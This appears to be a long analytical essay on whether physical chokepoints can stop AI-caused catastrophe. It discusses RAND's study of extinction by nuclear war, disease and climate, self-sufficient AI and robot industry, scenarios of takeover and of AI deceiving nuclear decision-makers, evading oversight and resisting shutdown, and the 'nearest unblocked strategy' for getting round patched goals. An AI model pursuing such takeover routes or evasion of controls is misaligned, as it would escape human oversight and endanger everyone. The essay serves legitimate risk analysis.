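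AI can often help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of such tasks. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The AI working alone often did better than the novices using it, so the novices may have lowered its performance. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from such results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

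AI agents are worse at deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good idea. One-sentence hints showed that the models already had much of the relevant knowledge. This suggests that AI may be more useful to someone who knows what to ask than to the novices in the trial.

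Scientists with legitimate aims also find that physical work holds them back. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44% said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey may have included too many frequent AI users, but it still fits the claim that better ideas do not remove the need for physical work, and these scientists have money, equipment and training that most attackers lack.

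Even a large gain in novices' skill might not raise the danger in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, which would be a serious increase but a smaller one than the gain in novices' success. They presumably think that other obstacles do more than novices' lack of skill to prevent such outbreaks.

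### Inputs that are hard to guard

The nuclear comparison is weakest where an input has ordinary uses. Enriched uranium has few legitimate buyers, so an unexpected order stands out. But hospitals, universities and companies buy general laboratory equipment every day, so anyone controlling access to it has to judge what each buyer intends.

Picking out malicious orders is difficult even with a very good check. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and a check flags 99% of malicious orders and only 1% of innocent ones. For every malicious order it catches, it will flag about 10,000 innocent ones. Investigators might be able to review every flagged order for a rare and expensive product, but for a common one they would be overwhelmed or start ignoring the alarms.

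A high price can also make an input scarce, but that protection weakens as the price falls. More people then buy the input, including more legitimate buyers, which makes a suspicious buyer harder to pick out. Nuclear material is different because cheaper equipment might make enrichment easier but would not remove the need for the material.

Self-replicating agents raise a deeper problem because a small amount can cause mass harm. An attacker needs more explosives to destroy more buildings, but a disease can spread from a few cases to a great many without any further material from the attacker. Thirty doublings turn one case into more than a billion, although real epidemics slow down long before that as people become immune or avoid each other. Mass death still requires a large physical effect, but the attacker does not have to supply most of it. Controls on materials therefore have to work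 before the agent starts to spread. After that, defenders must rely on detection, isolation and treatment.

Controls on biological materials also have gaps. Belfer Center researchers at Harvard call the screening of synthetic DNA orders a major gap in US control over access, because existing frameworks cover federally funded research but do not bind all private suppliers. According to CSIS, screening against a fixed list will probably miss new AI-generated sequences that do not match any known agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that no single federal law with enforceable penalties governs biosafety and biosecurity in the United States outside the programme for listed agents. Governments could close some of these gaps with binding rules, but the problem with lists is more fundamental, because an item can be listed only after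 someone has thought of it.

### Borrowed hands

An attacker who lacks a skill may be able to hire someone who has it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes how a superintelligence might build up industry quickly, partly by coaching unskilled construction workers through their phones. A less capable system, or a person using one, could try something similar on a smaller scale. The helpers would not need to share the goal, or even know about it, if each did one job that looked harmless.

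People who help an attacker weaken controls that depend on who the customer is, because an employee of a respectable laboratory can pass a check that a stranger would fail. But each helper also adds risk for the attacker, since they might ask questions, make mistakes or call the police. If the job is split into innocent-looking pieces, nobody present will understand the whole job when something goes wrong. An AI that is good at explaining and checking work could reduce the mistakes, but it would have more trouble preventing suspicion.

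Automated laboratories could replace some of these helpers. According to Asia Times, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments through a laboratory where computers control the equipment remotely. People set the goal, while the model proposed experiments and used the results to plan the next round. RAND researchers have also found that AI agents can start using specialised biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could lower the expertise a person needs.

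These facilities still have serious limits. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that people can automate only a fairly narrow range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run around the clock but need looking after, and whose reliability is still in question.

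As long as automated laboratories are few, they may help defenders. A company that runs experiments for remote customers sees every request and can refuse the dangerous ones, which nobody can do when people work in private. This advantage would shrink if the equipment became cheap enough for many people to own, and automation might then remove the skill barrier without anyone in a position to refuse dangerous experiments.

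### Robots and a working industrial base

An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would, unlike a human attacker, need to keep its computers powered, repaired and eventually replaced. People currently do most of that work, so if the AI killed everyone too early, it would soon stop running.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the point where this dependence ends. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes AI systems that, together with factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to run them, could keep growing without any human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years.

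The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and that hiding it could be difficult. The research organisation Forethought agrees in *The Industrial Explosion* that many routes to AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. It expects growth to begin with AI directing human workers and then move to factories run entirely by robots.

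If these writers are right, people should get some warning. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using data on US industry, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, an automated sector starting at a thousandth the size of today's world economy would take about ten years to match it. Mines, power stations and factories on that scale are far easier to notice than a small laboratory.

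But people could notice the factories without stopping them. Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy, because whoever has one first would gain great economic and military advantages. An AI might not need to hide its factories if companies and governments were competing to pay for them. The robotic version of the argument is weakest here, because it assumes that people would see the danger coming and try to prevent it, when they might see only faster growth and cheaper goods.

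The required base might also be smaller than the essay supposes. An AI that only needed to survive and rebuild could begin with the machines and spare parts people left behind. It would still have to replace worn-out chips and robots, and manufacturing now relies on long supply chains. But people designed those chains to produce large quantities cheaply, and an AI with different priorities might accept slower and simpler methods. None of these limits applies to an AI that does not care whether it survives, or to a human who uses AI to attack other people.

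### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is strongest for extinction, because each extra requirement for killing everyone, such as reaching scattered survivors, gives defenders another chance to stop the attempt. An AI that wanted to survive would also need its own industry.

When applied to mass-casualty events, the argument is very strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for engineered epidemics. Engineering an epidemic still takes skill, but many of the inputs have ordinary uses and the pathogen copies itself. Someone who wants to kill a million people can also choose an easier plan than one that would kill everyone.

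The argument is weakest for takeover, which need not involve mass destruction. An AI needs computing hardware to run on, but people may be willing to provide that, along with electricity, labour and the authority to make decisions. A takeover would also weaken the argument as it applies to extinction. The guards on dangerous materials protect humanity only while they answer to humans, and an AI that controlled governments could order them to stand aside.

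## RAND's test of three routes to extinction

The claim that mass harm needs scarce physical means is strongest for extinction. The most explicit attempt to check it for that case is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. The paper examines whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or a change in the climate.

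The RAND team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for any available tool to kill them all. They then tried to prove themselves wrong, which would take only one clear counterexample.

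Vermeer describes RAND's test as an analysis on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it a wargame. For each threat, the team worked out how an AI might exploit it and whether anyone would survive. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They gave no probability of extinction, because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

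The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because a scenario that would probably cause extinction does not refute it unless someone can prove that it would.

Vermeer says the team chose the three threats because people commonly regard them as existential risks. RAND's earlier assessment of global catastrophic risks for the US Department of Homeland Security (RAND, 2024) covered six hazards: these three, AI itself, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Starting with these three threats was sensible because researchers had already studied them in detail. But it means the list came from dangers people already worried about, not from a search for what an AI might be able to do.

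### What the team found

The world's nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that launching all of them would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The resulting fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

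This finding is fairly robust because it hardly depends on how clever the attacker is. RAND considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could gain control without permission. The stockpile is the same size in each case. The comparison with the dinosaurs is less convincing, because it shows only that a nuclear war would produce less ash than the disaster that killed them, and a smaller amount might still be enough to starve everyone. The finding also applies only to today's arsenals.

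For disease, the team's best-known number is that a pathogen lethal to 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. If a disease reaches a share r of N people and kills a share m of those it reaches, the number of survivors is:

S = N × (1 − r × m)

In a population of about 8.2 billion, a disease that infects everyone and kills 99.99% of them leaves 820,000 survivors. One that kills everyone it infects but misses one person in a thousand leaves 8.2 million. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99994% of the population. This is why the team saw isolated communities as the main obstacle. They thought an engineered disease might kill nearly everyone it infected, but expected some communities to cut themselves off, so an AI would have to find and kill them in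 some other way. According to The Sociable, the team could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

The number of survivors can make humanity's position look better than it is. If the 820,000 survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 people left, and they would have to find food and each other. The report acknowledges that a much smaller population without a working society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Humanity might then go extinct even though enough people had survived the attack to rebuild.

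The climate result was the most surprising. The team concluded that people could survive an acceleration of ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that AI's contribution is unclear, since the danger exists without AI.

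| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not with today's arsenals | Too few warheads for so scattered a population |
| Engineered disease | Undetermined | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Ordinary warming | No | People can move and adapt |
| Certain industrial gases | Yes, in principle | Producing huge quantities without being stopped |

These results are less reassuring than the hypothesis. The team found strong limits on nuclear war as a route to extinction, could not determine whether disease could cause it, and found that one form of climate change could kill everyone if somebody managed to carry it out. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to achieve, though not impossible.

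The climate case also shows how much the verdict on a category of harm depends on which plans the assessors examine. If the team had considered only carbon dioxide, it would have judged climate change survivable. But the more dangerous version requires industrial production on a scale that is hard to hide, which supports the idea that defenders can monitor a chokepoint.

The report recognises a further weakness in judging each method separately, which is that a capable attacker might combine several. Nuclear weapons that could not cause extinction alone might still contribute to it.

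### The four capabilities

The team also identified four things an AI would need:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection;
4. the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these capabilities would fail. This list is one item longer than the list of technologies, but it could make defense much easier, because defenders would need to deny an AI only one capability, whereas they would have to guard every technology. The list might even cover technologies nobody has thought of, since an AI would presumably still need some way to build and use an unknown weapon.

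This argument depends on each capability being necessary, and the aim of causing extinction is the one whose necessity is most doubtful. According to the report, extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless someone was seeking it. That conclusion partly follows from the question, because a study of whether a deliberate attempt could succeed will not find many accidents. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which nobody means to kill humanity. Machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels and other infrastructure for them replace farmland, and people who have lost their economic and political power starve. In another scenario, governments hand military decisions to automated systems, and a series of counterattacks grows into a war that kills almost everyone, although the governments intended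 to kill only their enemies.

Chin likewise describes a sudden loss of control in which the AI only has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that badly specified objectives and unsafe institutional incentives can produce dangerous behaviour without malice. So the methods RAND studied may require an AI that aims to cause extinction, though some other routes to extinction may not. Where that aim is required, a person could give it to the AI.

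The argument that an AI would need to survive without people is stronger, since an AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon stop running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so that some people would outlive it. Dependence on people is a good reason to doubt any plan in which the AI has to hunt down survivors, but a weak reason to doubt a plan whose effects continue by themselves, such as a long-lasting change to the atmosphere.

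The report also sets separate requirements for each scenario. As The Sociable presents them, the minimum requirements for the climate route do not include survival without people, and those for disease do not include persuasion or concealment. The four capabilities therefore look like a combined list of what the different scenarios need, and Vermeer's claim that an AI without all four would fail is stronger than the individual cases support.

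Control of physical systems is more likely to be necessary for every route, but it may become easier to get. According to the report, an AI could act physically through human helpers or generally capable robots. According to a later RAND paper on robotics, millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If so, an AI could gain physical control more easily as people buy more robots, even if AI itself did not improve.

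Persuasion and concealment are probably the closest to being met. When Vermeer's article appeared in 2025, developers had already observed AI with some capacity for scheming and deception. But in September 2026, Axios still listed hiding its actions among the things AI would have to do much better before it could cause a doomsday, along with gaining access to real-world systems, planning autonomously over the long term, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut it down. The list did not include the aim of extinction or survival without people. The lists differ partly because Axios also had loss of control in mind. Still, if people have not settled on what an AI would need, they should be careful about relying on the absence of one item.

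The four capabilities are useful warning signs, and evaluators can look for some of them without guessing which weapon an AI would choose. But they are more complete than the three technologies mainly because they are vaguer. An instruction to protect "key physical systems" helps only people who know which systems are key, and nobody knows that for a route that isn't on the list.

### The objection that AI need not keep to three fields

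The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, responded to the report the following month. It mainly objected that the report gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. It also argued that an AI could take control after killing relatively few people and cause extinction later, at any speed.

The Observatory agreed with the report's decision to study what AI could do rather than what it would want, and found the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's article. It noted, for example, that the report took seriously the danger of AI deceiving nuclear decision-makers or gaining unauthorised control of weapons, and excluded these as extinction risks only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

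One reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. The reader accepted that people cannot reason like a superhuman system, but argued that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction. On this view, a critic should begin by naming a strategy that RAND had missed.

An AI's tools would be limited, but there could still be many of them, and people may not know them all. It is fair to ask for a counterexample from a critic who claims that a particular fourth route exists, but the Observatory only has to show that the study gives no grounds for ruling one out. Anyone who found a workable route would also have a good reason not to publish it, so the lack of a detailed public example is weak evidence that there is none.

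Critch and Tsimerman published their scenarios in July 2025, partly to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They sort the scenarios by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. These five categories are defined to cover every case. One scenario depends on engineered disease, which RAND had covered, but the loss of farmland and the automated war in other scenarios do not fit neatly into RAND's three fields.

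That only partly meets the reader's request for a counterexample. The scenarios are stories without calculations, and Critch and Tsimerman count the death of "almost all" humans as omnicide, whereas RAND's standard was the death of everyone. The scattered survivors who prevent RAND's hypothetical AI from causing extinction might also survive the automated war. The loss of farmland is harder to dismiss, because it could continue for as long as the machines did.

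In *TASRA* (2023), an earlier classification of AI's risks to society, Critch and Russell observe that exhaustive classifications are especially useful if they reveal new risks or practical ways to improve safety. Sorting by intent helps here by drawing attention to the accidental deaths that RAND's question set aside. But it would take calculations like RAND's to show whether the farmland scenario could really happen.

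### From three cases to the rest

Some of RAND's findings apply to any method. Whatever the weapon, an attacker would have to reach people on remote islands, in polar stations and in communities that have shut themselves off, so anyone who proposes a new method should explain how it would do that. Other findings, such as the number of nuclear warheads, are relevant only to methods that use those weapons.

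The three threats RAND tested did not all fail as routes to extinction. If they had, and if they are the most dangerous threats people know of, it would have been reasonable to infer that less dangerous ones probably can't cause extinction either. That inference would still have covered only threats people already know about, and *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, considers it likely that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible.

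Even if all three routes had failed, and had been picked at random from all possible methods, the failures would be weak evidence that no method works, and an attacker needs only one. If a share q of all methods could work, the chance that three random ones all fail is (1 − q)³, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 63%. Three failures would therefore not be very surprising even if more than half of all methods could work. The real cases were not picked at random, so the 63% figure should not be taken as an estimate of the share that could work.

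RAND has also studied dangers outside the three fields. Its *Infinite Potential*, for instance, describes an exercise in which participants advised a US president on how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Vermeer's practical advice is mostly sound despite these doubts. Cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent warming gases and watching more closely for new diseases would all reduce known dangers, whether people or AI might exploit them. Vermeer also recommends AI safety research, partly because it would help with smaller, more certain harms.

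The advice against shutting down AI development is less well supported. Vermeer argues that people should not give up AI's benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, but how much weight the catastrophe deserves depends on its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance to 82 million. The study did not estimate how likely extinction is, even by the three routes it examined.

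## The argument that a better planner will find routes outside any list

The Existential Risk Observatory criticised RAND's study without naming a fourth route to extinction, and one reader thought a critic should name one. The Observatory's objection makes more sense to computer security specialists, who distrust any system considered safe only because nobody has found a way in.

### The security mindset

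Schneier, the critic of movie-plot threats, says that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. His example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique code that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. When he first heard of it, he thought of painting his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

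A bridge engineer needs only a design that stands up, but a security engineer needs one that withstands every attack, including attacks that only the opponent has thought of. A hundred failed attacks are weak evidence that a design meets this standard if the designer invented them all. In the early 1970s Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher that he thought no intelligence agency could break. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

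Cryptographers now look for arguments that cover all attacks at once. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, mentions Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret over an open line. Cryptographers have proved it secure, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. They don't have to list the attacks, because any successful attack within the proof's model would also solve one of those problems. Someone with a security mindset can therefore accept a short list of things to guard if a general argument supports it, but not if the only support is that nobody has thought of anything else.

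In the argument about AI, the same standard applies to catastrophes. People can list only the pathways they think of or recognise, and a superior optimizer will consider others. In most real-world domains, people don't know enough to show that all the others would fail. A list that looks complete to its writers may therefore give no protection against such an optimizer. The weakest claim here is that people can't rule out the other pathways, since that depends on how much they know about each domain.

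### Predicting the win without the moves

People who make this argument predict a defeat they can't describe, which can sound like an excuse. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, defends the prediction with an example from chess. A weak player can't predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and would guess the best move they can see, just as they would for an ordinary grandmaster. As Arbital points out, anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, could play at least as well by making those moves. Yet the belief that Kasparov is the better player still leads to a testable prediction, which is that the game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions in which he has won.

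Yudkowsky also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, because he knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend to know the way.

We can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps, even when no intelligence is involved. For example, about half of a thousand coin flips will come up heads. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* answers a similar point about a pinball machine by saying that the odds at each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up, whereas the prediction about Kasparov depends on knowing that he is trying to win.

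Knowing an agent's aim is not enough to predict the outcome, because the agent must also be able to achieve it. Kasparov built his record in games that started with equal armies, and a novice with enough extra pieces could beat him. Similarly, a skilled driver can't reach an airport on an island if the only bridge is down. Those who rely on chokepoints believe that defenders can block an AI's routes to catastrophe in the same way. Their opponents doubt that anyone knows all the routes.

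Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They tell a detailed story in which an AI called Sable destroys humanity, but offer it only as an illustration. They claim to know that a superintelligence would win a contest with humanity, but not how, much as a spectator can predict that a chess program will beat a novice without predicting the moves. Finding a flaw in the story would therefore do little to refute their argument. The story also adds little evidence for their conclusion, which needs separate support for the claim that a winning route exists.

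### Plans that people would not recognise

Cognitive uncontainability, our inability to hold all of an agent's strategies in mind, also has a strong form, in which the agent uses facts we don't know to make plans we would not recognise in advance as successful. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would not see why it should work.

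The strong form makes human review less useful. A chess novice who failed to foresee a clever move can often see its point once someone plays it through. Similarly, an ordinary surprise can go on the list once someone points it out. But a strongly uncontainable plan might look pointless or harmless even to an assessor who had read it.

The air conditioner example also illustrates a limit on what knowledge can do. An 11th-century reader who fully understood the sketch would still have had no electricity and no factory to make the parts. They would have known which industry to build, but building it would have taken a long time and attracted attention. The example supports the argument from physical limits about as well as it supports Yudkowsky's.

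### Rich domains

Whether people can contain an agent's strategies depends on the domain as well as on the agent. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- the space of options is too large and irregular for us to search it for all the best strategies;
- the known workings of the domain don't let us easily set absolute limits on what can happen or what a strategy can achieve.

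Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) meets neither condition. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1), so a computer can check every game almost instantly and confirm that the game ends in a draw if both players play perfectly.

Chess meets only the condition about size. Nobody can search all of it, but its rules are exact and set some limits that hold for any player. For example, even a brilliant player can't give checkmate with only a king. Chokepoint defenders hope that lacking a material such as enriched uranium sets the same kind of limit in the physical world.

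Players in a real chess match have many more options, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee or swapping two pieces while nobody is looking. Yudkowsky argues from cases like this that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world are connected to many others. He says people should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, unless it can only do something as narrow as reporting which statements follow from the standard axioms of mathematics.

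One in three is a cautious figure for a claim about "almost all" domains, but it is high enough to worry anyone who has to approve such a system. It is only the chance that people can't foresee the agent's strategies, and the chance that one of those strategies would cause a catastrophe could be much lower.

A little notation separates the two questions. Let v(r) be the chance that route r leads to catastrophe if someone tries it, and let G be all the routes that the guarded chokepoints block. The best remaining option for an attacker has the value

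V = max v(r), over all routes r outside G.

A better planner will get closer to V but can never exceed it. If V is close to zero, as in noughts and crosses, extra intelligence helps very little. So the two sides can agree about how clever an AI might be and still disagree about V. One side thinks physical facts keep V low for some kinds of harm, while the other thinks nobody can tell whether they do.

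### Whether known laws set useful limits

Some physical limits are as certain as anything people know. No signal travels faster than light, and no machine creates energy from nothing. But these limits exclude very few catastrophes, because neither an epidemic nor a coup would require breaking them.

Tighter limits exclude more, but they are also more likely to be wrong. A chemist in 1890 could have measured the energy of every known explosive and concluded that there was a maximum amount of energy a kilogram of any material could release. But the fission of a kilogram of uranium releases more than ten million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The chemist's measurements would have been correct, but the limit held only for chemical reactions, and nobody yet knew about nuclear ones. The discovery of fission later gave defenders one of their best limits, since a fission bomb needs material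 that is hard to make.

Software offers a cleaner test because people write it and can state exactly what it should do. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2013 researchers proved that it kept information confidential under a stated policy, using about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, Spectre, a newly discovered weakness in computer processors, broke the guarantee. It involved timing, and seL4's designers had not known they needed to prove anything about timing. Böhme calls such requirements black swan properties because people learn of them only when an attacker exploits their absence.

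Proofs have also held up very well. *The HACMS program* describes CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) with a formal proof that it translates correctly. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported that random testing had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. But CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. About six years of computing time found no bugs in the verified middle of the program, where every other compiler had them.

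Both cases suggest that a good general argument can hold up under an enormous amount of searching, and that it fails when its assumptions are wrong. The assumption that a nuclear bomb needs fissile material rests on thoroughly tested physics. The assumptions behind any limit on engineered disease are weaker, because biologists still can't predict much of what a changed organism will do. Nobody knows of a law that limits how far an AI could persuade people to hand over power. Real-world domains may well be rich in general and still contain a few places where a limit holds.

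### Patching a goal

Yudkowsky has a more specific reason to distrust lists of forbidden things, which he calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of more ways to make people happy, and the programmers penalise each bad idea before the AI can carry it out.

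| What the programmers have just penalised | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Give people heroin |
| Giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| Giving any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Invent a drug that is not on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Build a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Machines forcing heroin on people | Pay humans to do it |
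| Anyone drugging people against their will | Advertise heroin so that people choose it |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Go back to taking out the garbage |

The last patch seems to work. Then the AI becomes so capable that nobody can edit it if it resists, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Suppose an AI has preferences Uᵢ, and its best available option under them is Xᵢ, which people dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it, giving the AI new preferences Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The AI behaves better until it gains new options. Its best option is then Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

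Arbital gives three preconditions for this. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or search in some other way that can find a close substitute when one option is blocked. The domain must be rich enough that people can't check all the close substitutes. And people must be unable to specify exactly what they value, since otherwise they could tell the AI to avoid everything bad.

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a wargame tournament. The program used a rule that let damaged warships trade places with ships in the rear, which players had previously done only in desperation. The organisers weakened the rule for 1982, but their changes created more loopholes than they closed. One of the new designs included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet. The organisers could not foresee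 what their changes would allow, even though the game was small and they had written all its rules.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that he basically agreed, but took the problem as an argument against particular designs. He thought an AI that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed", so reasonable people will mostly work on something else. Yudkowsky suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI would end up maximising anything over a rich space of options. He expected that even Christiano's alternative, an AI that does what its overseers would approve of, would maximise something in this way at some point once someone worked out the details.

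### From an AI's goals to the world's defences

The happiness story is about changing what an AI wants. People who guard pathogens or uranium try to make certain steps fail rather than change the attacker's goal, and the argument is not equally strong in that case.

Blocking an attacker mostly avoids the difficulty of specifying human values. A lock on a uranium store works without a definition of happiness, and the guards know well enough what they want to prevent. It also matters more how much is lost by switching to another route. Cocaine suits the imaginary AI almost as well as heroin, so each patch barely hinders it. An attacker who can't get uranium may have to settle for a far less destructive weapon, in which case the block has achieved a great deal even though the attacker has found a way around it.

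Christiano's reply, on the other hand, is much weaker here. AI developers can avoid building a system that runs on a goal and a list of exceptions, but a free society can't easily avoid defending itself with a list of forbidden things, because it couldn't list everything that people are allowed to do. Arbital recommends the opposite approach for AI, letting the system act only within approved categories of strategy. People can do something like this with the computers, accounts and tools that an AI may use. A short list of permissions is much easier to check than a long list of dangers, though it protects people only while the AI stays within those permissions.

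People defending the real world also get less warning than the programmers in the story, who see each bad plan before the AI carries it out and can add another patch. Defenders may discover an unlisted route only when it causes a catastrophe.

### The need for experiments

A common objection is that intelligence can't replace experiments. Several theories may fit the same data, and an agent can't find out which is true just by thinking harder. On this view, a superintelligence with a very good plan for a new weapon would still have to build it, watch it fail and try again.

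The objection is right that some experiments are unavoidable, but a better planner may need far fewer. Suppose that one of 1,024 possible designs works and that each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 weeks on average, or almost ten years. An agent that could devise tests that each ruled out half of the remaining designs would need ten weeks. No agent, however intelligent, could guarantee success with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. Such efficient tests may not exist, so the real saving could be much smaller.

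How much smaller depends partly on how far AI can exceed human ability, which *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats as disputed. An AI could also learn from the huge number of published results, or choose a route that needs no new science, such as bribery. So the need for experiments will probably slow an AI down and make it more visible in fields such as biology, but it doesn't rule out a surprise.

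### A claim that no observation can refute

The open-list argument has a weakness that Herley identified in computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in could still come. The claim that a system is insecure therefore can't be proved wrong, however long the system is used without incident. Herley mentions using a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who considers such passwords insecure can still say that the theft is yet to come.

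The claim that an AI could find a route outside the list has the same form. No number of safe years or failed attempts to think of such a route would refute it. Adding "sufficiently intelligent" makes this worse, because nobody can show that an AI was intelligent enough. Herley makes the same complaint about the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

If no evidence can count against a safeguard, people will keep adding safeguards and never remove one. Even a sensible-sounding rule, such as using a different strong password for every account, can become impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. People could similarly use the possibility of unlisted routes to justify more precautions against AI than anyone could take.

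The best reply is that a claim can be impossible to refute and still be true, and that the burden of proof depends on who is asking for trust. A company that releases a model because its tests found no danger is relying on those tests being sufficient. One successful attack would refute that claim, but observation can't establish it. Böhme quotes Herley and P. C. van Oorschot, who deny that anyone can rigorously prove a real-world system invulnerable to all attacks. Someone who only says that a list hasn't been shown to be complete doesn't have to predict a catastrophe.

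Herley also explains that we can repair a claim that nobody can refute by stating a period of time or the conditions under which the evidence would count against it. For example, "A superintelligence would find a way" becomes testable if we restate it as "This model will find a way into this network within a week, although the network's designers left none."

Böhme suggests that researchers look for an attack that succeeds despite the defence, repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then look for the next attack. This should keep improving their defences, though they will never be final. The approach suits web browsers, whose makers can survive a break-in and issue a fix, but is a poor fit for AI takeover, which may leave nobody able to make repairs.

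### A network with no planted way in

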